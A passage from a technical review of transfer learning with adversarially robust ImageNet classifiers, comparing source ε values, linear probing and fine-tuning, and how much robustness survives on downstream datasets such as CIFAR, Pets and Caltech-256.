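| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.10 | 81.21 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 64.23 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 55.77 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 68.21 | 65.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 | 0.01 | 0 |
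| SUN397 | 54.69 | 53.45 | 53.43 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 46.84 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 90.52 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 83.85 | 0 | 0.01 |

The value of 1 for CIFAR-100 seems to come from full fine-tuning, where it is best for the other three architectures. With linear probing, 3 is best for all four. The "ten times smaller" rule is also approximate, since Aircraft, Caltech-101 and Cars do best at 0.5 or 1 with linear probing.

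The exact best ε is often uncertain because noise can move a single result by about two points, but the difference between large and small values is much clearer. On the CIFAR datasets, accuracy climbs steadily up to ε = 3, while on most of the others it changes little up to about ε = 0.1 and then falls.

Larger networks lose less accuracy at a large ε. With linear probing on Pets, accuracy at ε = 3 is lower than at ε = 0 by 13.3 points for ResNet-18, 8.4 for ResNet-50, and 5.1 for WRN-50-4. A value that suits a wide network may therefore be too large for a small one.

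*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) used publicly released robust ResNet-50s on other downstream tasks and also found that performance on clean data falls as ε rises, though less steeply than on ImageNet.

### The granularity hypothesis

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on a dataset's granularity, meaning how fine the details that separate its classes are. Telling two bird species apart may require seeing a small marking on the wing, whereas telling a truck from a frog does not require such fine detail.

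They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which a single pixel determines the class:

$$x_{0,0} = \delta\, y, \qquad x_{i,j} = 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

In a two-class dataset where every image is black except for one pixel of brightness δ in class 1 images, an ordinary model should transfer perfectly however small δ is, because the classes are always separable. But a robust model has learned to ignore changes of size ε. If δ is smaller than ε, the model gives both classes the same features, and a new final layer cannot separate them. Datasets with finer distinctions between classes therefore need a smaller ε.

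Real robust models are more sensitive than this. The ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3 correctly classifies 37% of Birdsnap images among 500 species, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing. Adversarial training on ImageNet trains a model to keep its ImageNet prediction the same when the image is perturbed, but some of its features can still change.

δ is also hard to determine for photographs. Two 224 × 224 colour images whose corresponding values all differ by 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, are about 39 apart in ℓ2, so two photographs of different birds are very unlikely to be within 3 of each other. The relevant quantity is presumably the smallest change that would turn one species into another without changing the pose, lighting or background. Salman and colleagues had no way to measure this and used image resolution as a crude substitute.

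Deng and colleagues' theory doesn't explain the variation either. Their bound on the target error has one term for errors in the shared representation and one for fitting the new task. The source ε affects only the representation term, and every target task uses the same representation, so the theory gives no reason for the best ε to differ between CIFAR-10 and Pets.

### How enlarging an image changes distances

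CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the ImageNet models receive images of 224 × 224. The simplest way to enlarge them is to copy each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, so that one pixel becomes 49. If two small images differ by d in one value, the enlarged images differ by d in 49 values, and the ℓ2 distance becomes

$$\sqrt{49\, d^2} = 7d$$

A class difference of 0.5 thus becomes 3.5. A model that ignores changes of size 3 can use this difference after enlargement but not before. Differences spread over many pixels also grow by a factor of 7, because copying multiplies every squared difference by 49.

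The factor depends on how images are resized and cropped. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, multiplies the length of a change to one isolated pixel by about 4.7, so 0.5 becomes about 2.4. For a change that is uniform over a broad area, the factor is still close to 7. Salman and colleagues enlarged test images to 256 × 256 and kept the central 224 × 224, which would make the factor 8 if pixels were simply copied. During training they enlarged random crops, so the factor varied from image to image.

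This calculation may explain why large values of ε do so little harm on CIFAR. Enlarging the images increases the differences between classes, but the source ε stays the same.

### Shrinking all twelve datasets

To test whether resolution explains the difference between CIFAR and the other datasets, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer experiments. If it does, the other datasets should now behave like CIFAR. The table compares ResNet-50 source models under linear probing, in per cent.

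| Dataset | Original images, ε = 0 | Original images, ε = 3 | Shrunken images, ε = 0 | Shrunken images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 79.63 | 94.81 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 75.42 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 40.34 | 13.16 | 24.19 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 59.59 | 41.28 | 43.83 |

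On the original images, the model with ε = 3 does better than the ordinary one on only three of the twelve datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Aircraft. On the shrunken images it does better on all twelve, and ε = 3 is the best of the ten values on nine of them. The CIFAR-10 results barely change, as expected, because its images were already 32 × 32.

The shift is weaker with full fine-tuning. For ResNet-50, ε = 3 is best on only four of the shrunken datasets, and accuracy on Birdsnap stays between 51.3% and 52.6% at every ε.

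Salman and colleagues say that the experiment supports their hypothesis but is not conclusive. One reason for caution is that shrinking and re-enlarging a photograph does not move the classes further apart. If each 7 × 7 block is replaced by its average, the ℓ2 distance between two images cannot rise, so the test doesn't recreate the sevenfold increase in the calculation above.

Shrinking the images removes fine detail, which robust models seem to rely on less than ordinary ones do. This fits a looser version of the hypothesis, that a large ε is harmful only when the images contain useful fine detail.

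Utrera and colleagues report a result consistent with this. They removed about the highest 14% of spatial frequencies from Caltech-101 images, which takes out fine detail without changing the image size. After they fine-tuned the last three blocks, the robust model (ε = 3) scored 85.3% and the ordinary one 80.7%.

The robust model reaches 69% accuracy on shrunken Pets images, far below the ordinary model's 91% on the originals, so shrinking the images is not a way to improve accuracy.

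### Similarity to ImageNet as a rival explanation

Utrera and colleagues proposed that the best ε depends on how similar the new dataset is to ImageNet. In their view, a large ε destroys low-level features learned from ImageNet, which are useful on similar datasets but matter less on very different ones.

With 1,600 downstream images, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 was more accurate than one trained with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (83.47% against 81.10%) and CIFAR-100 (44.49% against 40.82%). The model trained with the larger limit was more accurate on the house numbers of SVHN (76.77% against 75.24%) and the Japanese characters of KMNIST (85.52% against 83.66%).

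Granularity might explain the pattern, since the thick, high-contrast strokes of a character could survive a larger perturbation than the details that separate the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Resolution alone can't explain it, because all of these datasets have small images.

Similarity to ImageNet can't easily explain the order of the datasets in the results of Salman and colleagues. CIFAR and Caltech-256 both contain photographs of everyday objects, but the best ε differs greatly between them. Blurred photographs look less like ImageNet than sharp ones, though, so the shrinking test doesn't rule this explanation out. A better test would vary the detail that separates the classes while keeping the resolution and general subject fixed, for instance by labelling the same photographs either by dog breed or by broad animal group.

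### The cost of using one ε for everything

The detailed results of Salman and colleagues show roughly how much a practitioner would lose by using the same source model for every dataset. For each ε, the table gives the shortfall from the best ε for each dataset, in percentage points. The averages cover all twelve datasets, and all models are ResNet-50s.

| Source ε | Linear probing, average loss | Linear probing, largest loss | Full fine-tuning, average loss | Full fine-tuning, largest loss |
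|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 21.5 (CIFAR-100) | 0.4 | 2.2 (CIFAR-100) |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 16.3 (CIFAR-100) | 0.4 | 1.8 (CIFAR-100) |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 13.8 (CIFAR-100) | 0.7 | 1.5 (DTD) |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 (CIFAR-100) | 0.7 | 1.9 (DTD) |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.2 (DTD) | 1.2 | 3.2 (DTD) |
| 3 | 5.7 | 12.1 (Birdsnap) | 2.3 | 5.1 (DTD) |
| 5 | 8.8 | 18.2 (Birdsnap) | 3.0 | 6.7 (Caltech-256) |

With linear probing, the best single choice is ε = 0.5, which averages about two points below the best ε for each dataset. Using ε = 3 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.05 for the other ten reduces that gap to 0.6 points, so most of the benefit of choosing ε per dataset comes from deciding whether it should be large or small.

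With full fine-tuning, a poorly chosen robust model is a bigger risk than not using one at all. The ordinary model loses only 0.4 points on average, while the robust model trained with ε = 3 loses 2.3.

These figures probably overstate the losses a little, because the best of ten noisy results tends to be partly due to chance. They also depend on the mix of datasets and on the network. For linear probing from WRN-50-4, for example, the best single value is 0.03 instead of 0.5, with an average loss of 1.3 points.

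### Source models trained with an ℓ∞ limit

Salman and colleagues also tested source models trained with an ℓ∞ limit, but only on the two CIFAR datasets. These are the clean accuracies for ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Dataset and method | ε = 0 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear probing | 78.16 | 90.55 | 91.51 | 92.74 | 93.35 | 93.68 |
| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 97.14 | 97.69 | 97.84 | 97.98 | 97.92 | 98.01 |
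| CIFAR-100, linear probing | 55.57 | 72.89 | 74.16 | 76.22 | 77.17 | 76.70 |
| CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning | 84.75 | 86.12 | 86.48 | 87.06 | 86.90 | 86.21 |

On CIFAR-10 with full fine-tuning, accuracy rises from 97.14% at ε = 0 to 98.01% at ε = 8/255, which removes about 30% of the errors. The choice among 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 hardly matters, because their accuracies are within 0.09 points of each other, or nine of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, however, 8/255 is too large.

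With linear probing, even the smallest limit (0.5/255) provides most of the gain, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12 points out of a possible 15.5. This limit is larger than it may seem, because changing every value by 0.5/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.76.

The best ℓ2 model beats the best ℓ∞ model in all four comparisons, but by at most 2.3 points. That is about the size of the noise, so it is weak evidence for preferring ℓ2. Utrera and colleagues also found that, with 3,200 training images, their ℓ2 model (ε = 3) beat both of their ℓ∞ models on all six datasets.

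Source models trained with the same ε can still differ. With ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, the ResNet-50 that Utrera and colleagues used reached 47.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while the one from Salman and colleagues reached 54.5%. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Utrera and colleagues' 8/255 model did a point worse than their 4/255 model, whereas in the table above 8/255 is slightly better. The adaptation methods also differed, which may explain part of this discrepancy, but it is safer to compare values of ε among checkpoints (saved models) trained with the same procedure.

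### Choosing among published checkpoints

Salman and colleagues released all their ImageNet models, so a practitioner can try several values of ε without running adversarial training. If the aim is clean accuracy, the following procedure is reasonable.

1. Set aside some of the training images for validation, and don't use the test set until the end. With 1,000 validation images and accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about one point, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.
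2. Choose one architecture and one family of checkpoints, including the ordinary model. The ℓ2 models are the better starting point because there are results for them on many more datasets.
3. Run linear probes at ε = 0, 0.1, 1 and 3. For small images that need enlarging, expect 1 or 3 to do best. For detailed photographs, expect 0 or 0.1, with 1 a possibility.
4. Try the values on either side of the winner. If 3 wins, for example, try 5 as well.
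5. Repeat the comparison with the planned method of adaptation, using the best two or three robust models and the ordinary one, with several random seeds. A linear probe can't settle the choice for full fine-tuning, since the best ε for ResNet-50 on Aircraft falls from 1 to 0.05 between the two methods.
6. If the robust model's lead is smaller than the variation between seeds, use the ordinary model.

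When ε is too large, reducing it raises validation accuracy, and full fine-tuning recovers much of the lost accuracy. On Pets, raising ε from 0 to 3 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.4 points with linear probing but by 4.1 with full fine-tuning. If the granularity hypothesis is right, the extra errors should mostly be confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier. A linear probe should also do poorly on its own training images, because the backbone's features no longer contain the details it needs.

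When ε is too small, increasing it keeps raising accuracy, as on CIFAR. This is easy to miss if the search stops at 0.1, because the gain there already looks like a success. With linear probing on CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 gains about 8 points at ε = 0.1 and another 14 at ε = 3.

If the result at one ε is far out of line with those at neighbouring values, the cause is probably something other than ε. For example, linear probing of a WRN-50-4 on Cars gives 49.46% accuracy at ε = 0.25, 38.77% at 0.5 and 48.73% at 1. Nothing about the dataset would explain an 11-point drop at one intermediate value, so it makes sense to rerun the probe and check the checkpoint before ruling out ε = 0.5.

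## Does robustness survive adaptation on ordinary images?

A robust source model can stay partly resistant to attack after adaptation on ordinary images, but the amount varies widely. In published tests of a frozen backbone with a new final layer, robust accuracy has ranged from 0% to 85%. Updating all the weights usually gives better clean accuracy but often destroys most of the robustness.

### Why a frozen backbone can stay robust

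A linear probe computes its class scores as f(x) = W g(x), where g(x) is the backbone's list of features for image x and W has one row of weights per class. Suppose the model correctly prefers class y to class j. An attack that adds δ to the image changes the gap between the two scores by the product of W_y − W_j and g(x + δ) − g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is no larger than the length of the first vector times the length of the second. If s_y and s_j are the two scores on the original image, the attack therefore fails when

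$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \frac{s_y-s_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}\quad\text{for every other class } j$$

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved essentially this criterion for any backbone, however it was trained, in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. For example, if the score gap is 3 and the weight difference has length 1.5, the features can move by almost 2 without changing the answer.

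Adversarial training on ImageNet tends to limit how far a small perturbation can shift the features, because large shifts make ImageNet predictions easier to change. Freezing the backbone preserves this stability, at least for images similar to those in the source data. Robustness on the new task also depends on how well the frozen features separate the new classes.

Fine-tuning on ordinary images removes the penalty for errors on attacked images, which had kept the features stable. If a faint pattern helps to predict the new labels, training will make the backbone rely on it, even if a tiny perturbation could erase the pattern.

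### Retraining a little or a lot of the network

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested which layers hold the robustness. They divided networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks each, reset the last few blocks to random values, and retrained only those blocks on unaltered images from the same dataset.

Before this retraining, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 was 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Retraining only the final blocks left robust accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, but it dropped suddenly as retraining extended to earlier blocks.

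They also moved frozen backbones to new datasets and trained only the final layer. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent.

| Source and downstream data | Attack ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary source, clean / robust | Robust source, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 |
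| Half the CIFAR-100 classes to the other half | 8/255 | 71.44 / 0.00 | 58.48 / 15.86 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 |

Some robustness clearly survives, since the ordinary models have almost none. But adversarial training directly on the downstream dataset does much better. With the same ImageNet-style network and ε = 5/255, it reached 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100. The probes reached roughly half those accuracies, or a little less.

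Shafahi and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 result with the source model's roughly 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet and concluded that most of the robustness had survived. This seems too generous, because ImageNet is a harder task with 1,000 classes, and the source model classified only 59% of clean ImageNet images correctly. The attack caused errors on a little over half of the ImageNet images that the source model had classified correctly, compared with about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images that the probe had classified correctly.

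They also replaced the single new layer with a small network of up to five hidden layers. On an ordinary ImageNet backbone, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD from 0.00% to 6.61%. The gain was not real robustness, because a second attack, less prone to gradient masking, brought accuracy back to 0.00%. With a robust backbone, robustness held up under both attacks, so it doesn't depend on the new part being a single linear layer. All these tests predate AutoAttack, which might give lower figures.

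The frozen backbone looks best when labels are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues trained a linear probe on ordinary images from subsets of CIFAR-100, and compared it with adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning of the same robust ImageNet model. With very few images per class, the probe had both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust than the probe, but the probe still had the highest clean accuracy and took about a third of the time. One likely reason the probe does well with few images is that it trains only a single layer, which has fewer weights to overfit.

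### Keeping the new features close to the old ones

Between freezing the backbone and letting it change freely, there is a compromise. Shafahi and colleagues updated all the weights but added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust source model:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; \ell\big(z(x,\theta),y,w\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x,\theta)-z_0(x,\theta_r)\big\|_2$$

Here z(x, θ) is the feature list from the backbone being trained, z₀(x, θ_r) is the list from the original robust backbone, and w denotes the weights of the new final layer. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea comes from lifelong learning, where the goal is to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones.

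They trained only the final layer for 10,000 steps, then trained the backbone as well for another 10,000. To save time, they computed the old features once for each image and stored them, so they could not use data augmentation. The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255.

| Penalty λ | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, clean / robust | Half of CIFAR-100 to the other half, clean / robust |
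|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.15 / 4.70 | 73.30 / 1.92 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 / 17.61 | 66.96 / 10.52 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 / 17.55 | 63.32 / 15.68 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 / 18.62 | 55.14 / 17.26 |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05 / 17.70 | 58.48 / 15.86 |

On CIFAR-10, a penalty of λ = 0.005 raises clean accuracy seven points above the frozen backbone's with almost no loss of robustness. Reducing λ to 0.001 adds another seven points but loses almost three quarters of the robustness. With a negligible penalty (λ = 0.0000001), clean accuracy reaches 89.07% and robust accuracy falls to 0.61%.

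The best λ depends on the task. When the source and downstream data are different halves of CIFAR-100, setting λ to 0.005 loses a third of the robustness, while 0.01 preserves nearly all of it and still adds five points of clean accuracy. A practitioner would therefore need to try several values and attack some validation images at each one. This takes much less compute than attacking every training batch.

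The penalty compares features only on unaltered images, so a network could match the old features on those images and still become more sensitive to small changes in them. The results suggest that a strong enough penalty prevents this in practice, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### A bound on the damage from an attack

Nern and colleagues also proved a bound on how much an attack can raise the average loss of a linear probe. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

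$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\;\le\; L(W)\,C_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2\;+\;C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected loss under attack minus the expected loss on clean images. On the right, L(W) measures the size of the final layer's weights. For cross-entropy, it is the length of the longest row of W. C₁ is the maximum rate at which the loss can rise as the scores change, and equals 2 for cross-entropy.

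The average that follows is the adversarial sensitivity score. It averages, over n images, the largest feature shift that any perturbation within ε can cause in each image. The last term accounts for using a finite sample, where C₂ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, this term is only about 0.014 times C₂, so the sensitivity score and the weights usually matter more.

Nern and colleagues tested the sample version of the bound, which omits the last term, with one public model adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and another trained on ImageNet. They fitted linear probes for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, a set of scene photographs.

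The bound held in all six cases but was 12 to 55 times larger than the measured increase in loss. For the ImageNet model on Intel Image, the bound was 7.7 and the measured increase was 0.14. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a bound of 7.7 can't rule out complete failure.

The bound is loose because it assumes that the features always shift in the direction that most harms the final layer, and that the loss always rises at its fastest rate. The criterion for single images is also strict. With the CIFAR-100 model, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images withstood the attack, but only 13.4% met the criterion. Every image that met the criterion withstood the attack, but meeting it doesn't guarantee robustness in practice, because Nern and colleagues used an attack to search for the largest feature shift and may have missed a larger one.

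The sensitivity score is more useful for comparing datasets. It needs no labels, so a practitioner can calculate it before adapting the model. For the ImageNet model, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. After linear probing, robust accuracy was 85% on Intel Image, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. A much higher score on the new images than on the source images is a good warning that a linear probe won't be robust.

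Scores from different backbones are not comparable. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the score ten times larger.

The bound also gives a reason to keep the final layer's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, attacks raised the CIFAR-100 model's loss on CIFAR-10 by 0.46 instead of 0.74. Robust accuracy may not have improved, though, because shrinking all the weights equally makes a model less confident without changing any of its answers.

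### When full fine-tuning keeps more robustness

The same study compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and a two-stage method that trains the final layer first and then all the weights. The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent after training on ordinary images.

| Source model | Downstream dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
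| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

With the CIFAR-100 source model, linear probing keeps the most robustness on every dataset. Full fine-tuning nearly eliminates it on CIFAR-10, as Shafahi and colleagues also found. With the ImageNet source model, the order reverses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the adaptation method makes almost no difference on Intel Image.

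One explanation is that the frozen ImageNet backbone was extremely sensitive on Fashion-MNIST, whose small images had to be enlarged, so freezing it preserved fragile features. Full fine-tuning reduced the sensitivity score from 53.2 to 9.0, and the two-stage method reduced it to 5.1. Freezing is therefore a good way to keep robustness only if the backbone is already robust on the new images.

There are two reasons for caution about the high figures. First, the attack seems to have been fairly mild, as it raised the ImageNet model's loss on ImageNet only from 1.38 to 1.64. Second, Nern and colleagues measured loss using attacks that maximise cross-entropy. If the accuracy figures come from the same kind of attack, some of the fine-tuned models' apparent robustness could be due to gradient masking. Testing the models with AutoAttack would help settle this.

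### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

Robustness also depends on when training stops. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, attacked models repeatedly during adaptation, as often as every 50 steps at the start. Their starting model was an ordinary vision transformer, pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k without adversarial examples. The study therefore shows how fine-tuning affects an ordinary model's limited robustness, but it can't show whether the benefits of adversarial source training survive. They used a 15-step PGD attack with ℓ∞ ε = 1/255, much weaker than the attacks Shafahi and colleagues used.

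They compared seven strategies. Besides linear probing and full fine-tuning, these were:

- BitFit, which updates only the bias terms (the constants that layers add to their outputs)
- LoRA, which adds a compact update to the weight matrices in the attention layers, where the network combines information from different parts of the image
- Adapter, which inserts small trainable layers
- Compacter, a compressed version of Adapter
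- (IA)³, which learns factors that rescale the network's internal signals.

On Caltech-256, four of the strategies (BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning) reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

Part of the early rise in robust accuracy is unavoidable because the new final layer starts with random weights. Clean accuracy therefore starts near zero, and robust accuracy can't exceed it. The later decline is more informative because clean accuracy stays high while robustness falls, which suggests that the last gains in clean accuracy come partly from fragile patterns. On Caltech-256 and the bird species and dog breed datasets, robust accuracy fell sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points.

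Li and colleagues ranked the strategies by the area under a curve of clean and robust accuracy. Each strategy's curve runs through the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from that strategy beat on both measures. A larger area means better trade-offs between the two.

| Strategy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
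| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit is best on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that updating only the edges of a network suits simple tasks, while complex tasks need changes around the attention layers. The figures support this only weakly. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three complex datasets, and Adapter, which also works around the attention layers, has the smallest area on two of them. If someone had to choose one strategy without testing, BitFit would be the safer choice. (The percentage leads in the paper's text seem to be attached to the wrong datasets, so the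 areas are more reliable.)

The paper also includes a small mathematical model in which updating more weights appears to let a classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features, but this effect comes from a mistake in the calculation. In the model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change the sign of the output and so can't change any prediction. The mistake is to treat two copies of the same random feature as independent.

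### One round of adversarial tuning for many tasks

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes ZePAD, a defence that puts the adversarial step between source training and adaptation. The defender takes two public backbones, trained without labels by different methods, and adversarially fine-tunes both once on a single dataset. A third backbone trains only on clean images. For each new task, the defender freezes all three and trains new classification layers on ordinary images.

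ZePAD combines the three predictions according to confidence. If a branch gives its top class a probability of m, its weight is proportional to

$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

So a branch with m = 0.9 has about six times as much influence as one with m = 0.5. The clean branch should be more confident on ordinary images, and the adversarially tuned branches should be more confident on attacked images.

The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 10/255, averaged over eleven public backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10. The middle column tests the main claim, that robustness carries over to a new dataset, because the adversarial tuning there used CIFAR-10 instead of the downstream dataset.

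| Downstream dataset | No defence | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 | ZePAD tuned on the downstream dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (objects) | 82.6 / 52.0 | 84.9 / 73.2 | 82.5 / 73.1 |
| ANIMALS10 | 88.5 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 73.9 | 98.1 / 88.5 |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1 / 33.2 | 65.3 / 51.3 | 73.4 / 62.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.2 / 17.2 | 83.3 / 55.0 | 94.5 / 74.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4 / 13.1 | 77.1 / 59.5 | 94.6 / 87.0 |

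A single round of tuning improves both clean and robust accuracy on all five datasets. On STL10, whose classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's, it works as well as tuning for the task itself. On traffic signs and house numbers, its robust accuracy is at least 20 points lower than with tuning for the task itself.

These figures are not comparable with the PGD results above, because the attacker designs perturbations to disrupt a public backbone without knowing the downstream task or having the finished classifier. Even in the tests the paper calls "white-box", the attacker knows the two public backbones but not the third. An attacker with full access to the deployed system could use the gradients of all three branches together, which would be a much harder test.

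Much of the protection also comes from having several backbones. In one test on ANIMALS10, robust accuracy was 35.5% with no defence, 59.4% with the three branches but no adversarial tuning, and 74.7% with the full method, so about 60% of the gain came without adversarial tuning. ZePAD is promising against attackers who have only the public backbone, but it is weak evidence that robustness to PGD or AutoAttack would survive a change of task.

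### Proofs for transformers that learn from examples

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for training robustly once. The models it studies adapt to a new task without weight updates. Their input contains N labelled, unaltered examples of the task, followed by an image or other item to classify, which an attacker may have perturbed.

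In each task, an item with label y (+1 or −1) has the form

$$x = y\,U a$$

where a is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The matrix U rotates the data (and may also reflect it) and differs from task to task, while μ and Σ are always the same. The most robust possible classifier for a task uses the weights

$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero when there is no attack and grows with ε. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.001. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 100, so the classifier relies mainly on the faint but consistent feature. At τ = 1 they become 0.5 and about 0.1, and it relies mainly on the strong one.

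This form shows why robustness can transfer. The value of τ depends on ε, μ and Σ but not on U, so it is the same for every task. Adversarial pretraining can teach the model how heavily to discount faint features, and the examples in the input then reveal the rotation. The paper proves that, with enough layers, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks roughly as

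$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

where T is the number of pretraining tasks. Ordinary pretraining leaves a permanent gap, even with unlimited data, unless all the directions that carry signal have the same variance. In that special case, discounting scales every weight equally and changes no predictions.

The proofs also show that adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and that robust prediction needs more data for each task. Ordinary prediction needs one example per task to come within a small margin of the lowest possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the input's dimension to reach the same margin.

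Image models in use are far from this setting. The proofs assume a simplified, linear form of attention and data from normal distributions with a shared mean and covariance. Photographs of birds and traffic signs differ by more than a rotation, so the right amount of discounting could change from one dataset to another. Practitioners also usually adapt image classifiers by training weights, which the proofs don't cover.

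The paper includes small experiments with more realistic six-layer transformers, on two-class tasks whose classes didn't appear in pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. With two equally common classes, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack, so the robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely above that baseline.

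## Adversarial fine-tuning: does a robust source model still help?

When training on the new task also uses adversarial examples, a robust source model usually gives a better result than an ordinary one. With a frozen backbone, a robust source model can give useful robustness where an ordinary one gives almost none. With full fine-tuning the advantage is less reliable, and in the largest benchmark the best models came from ordinary pretraining on a larger dataset.

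### Adversarial pretraining for CIFAR

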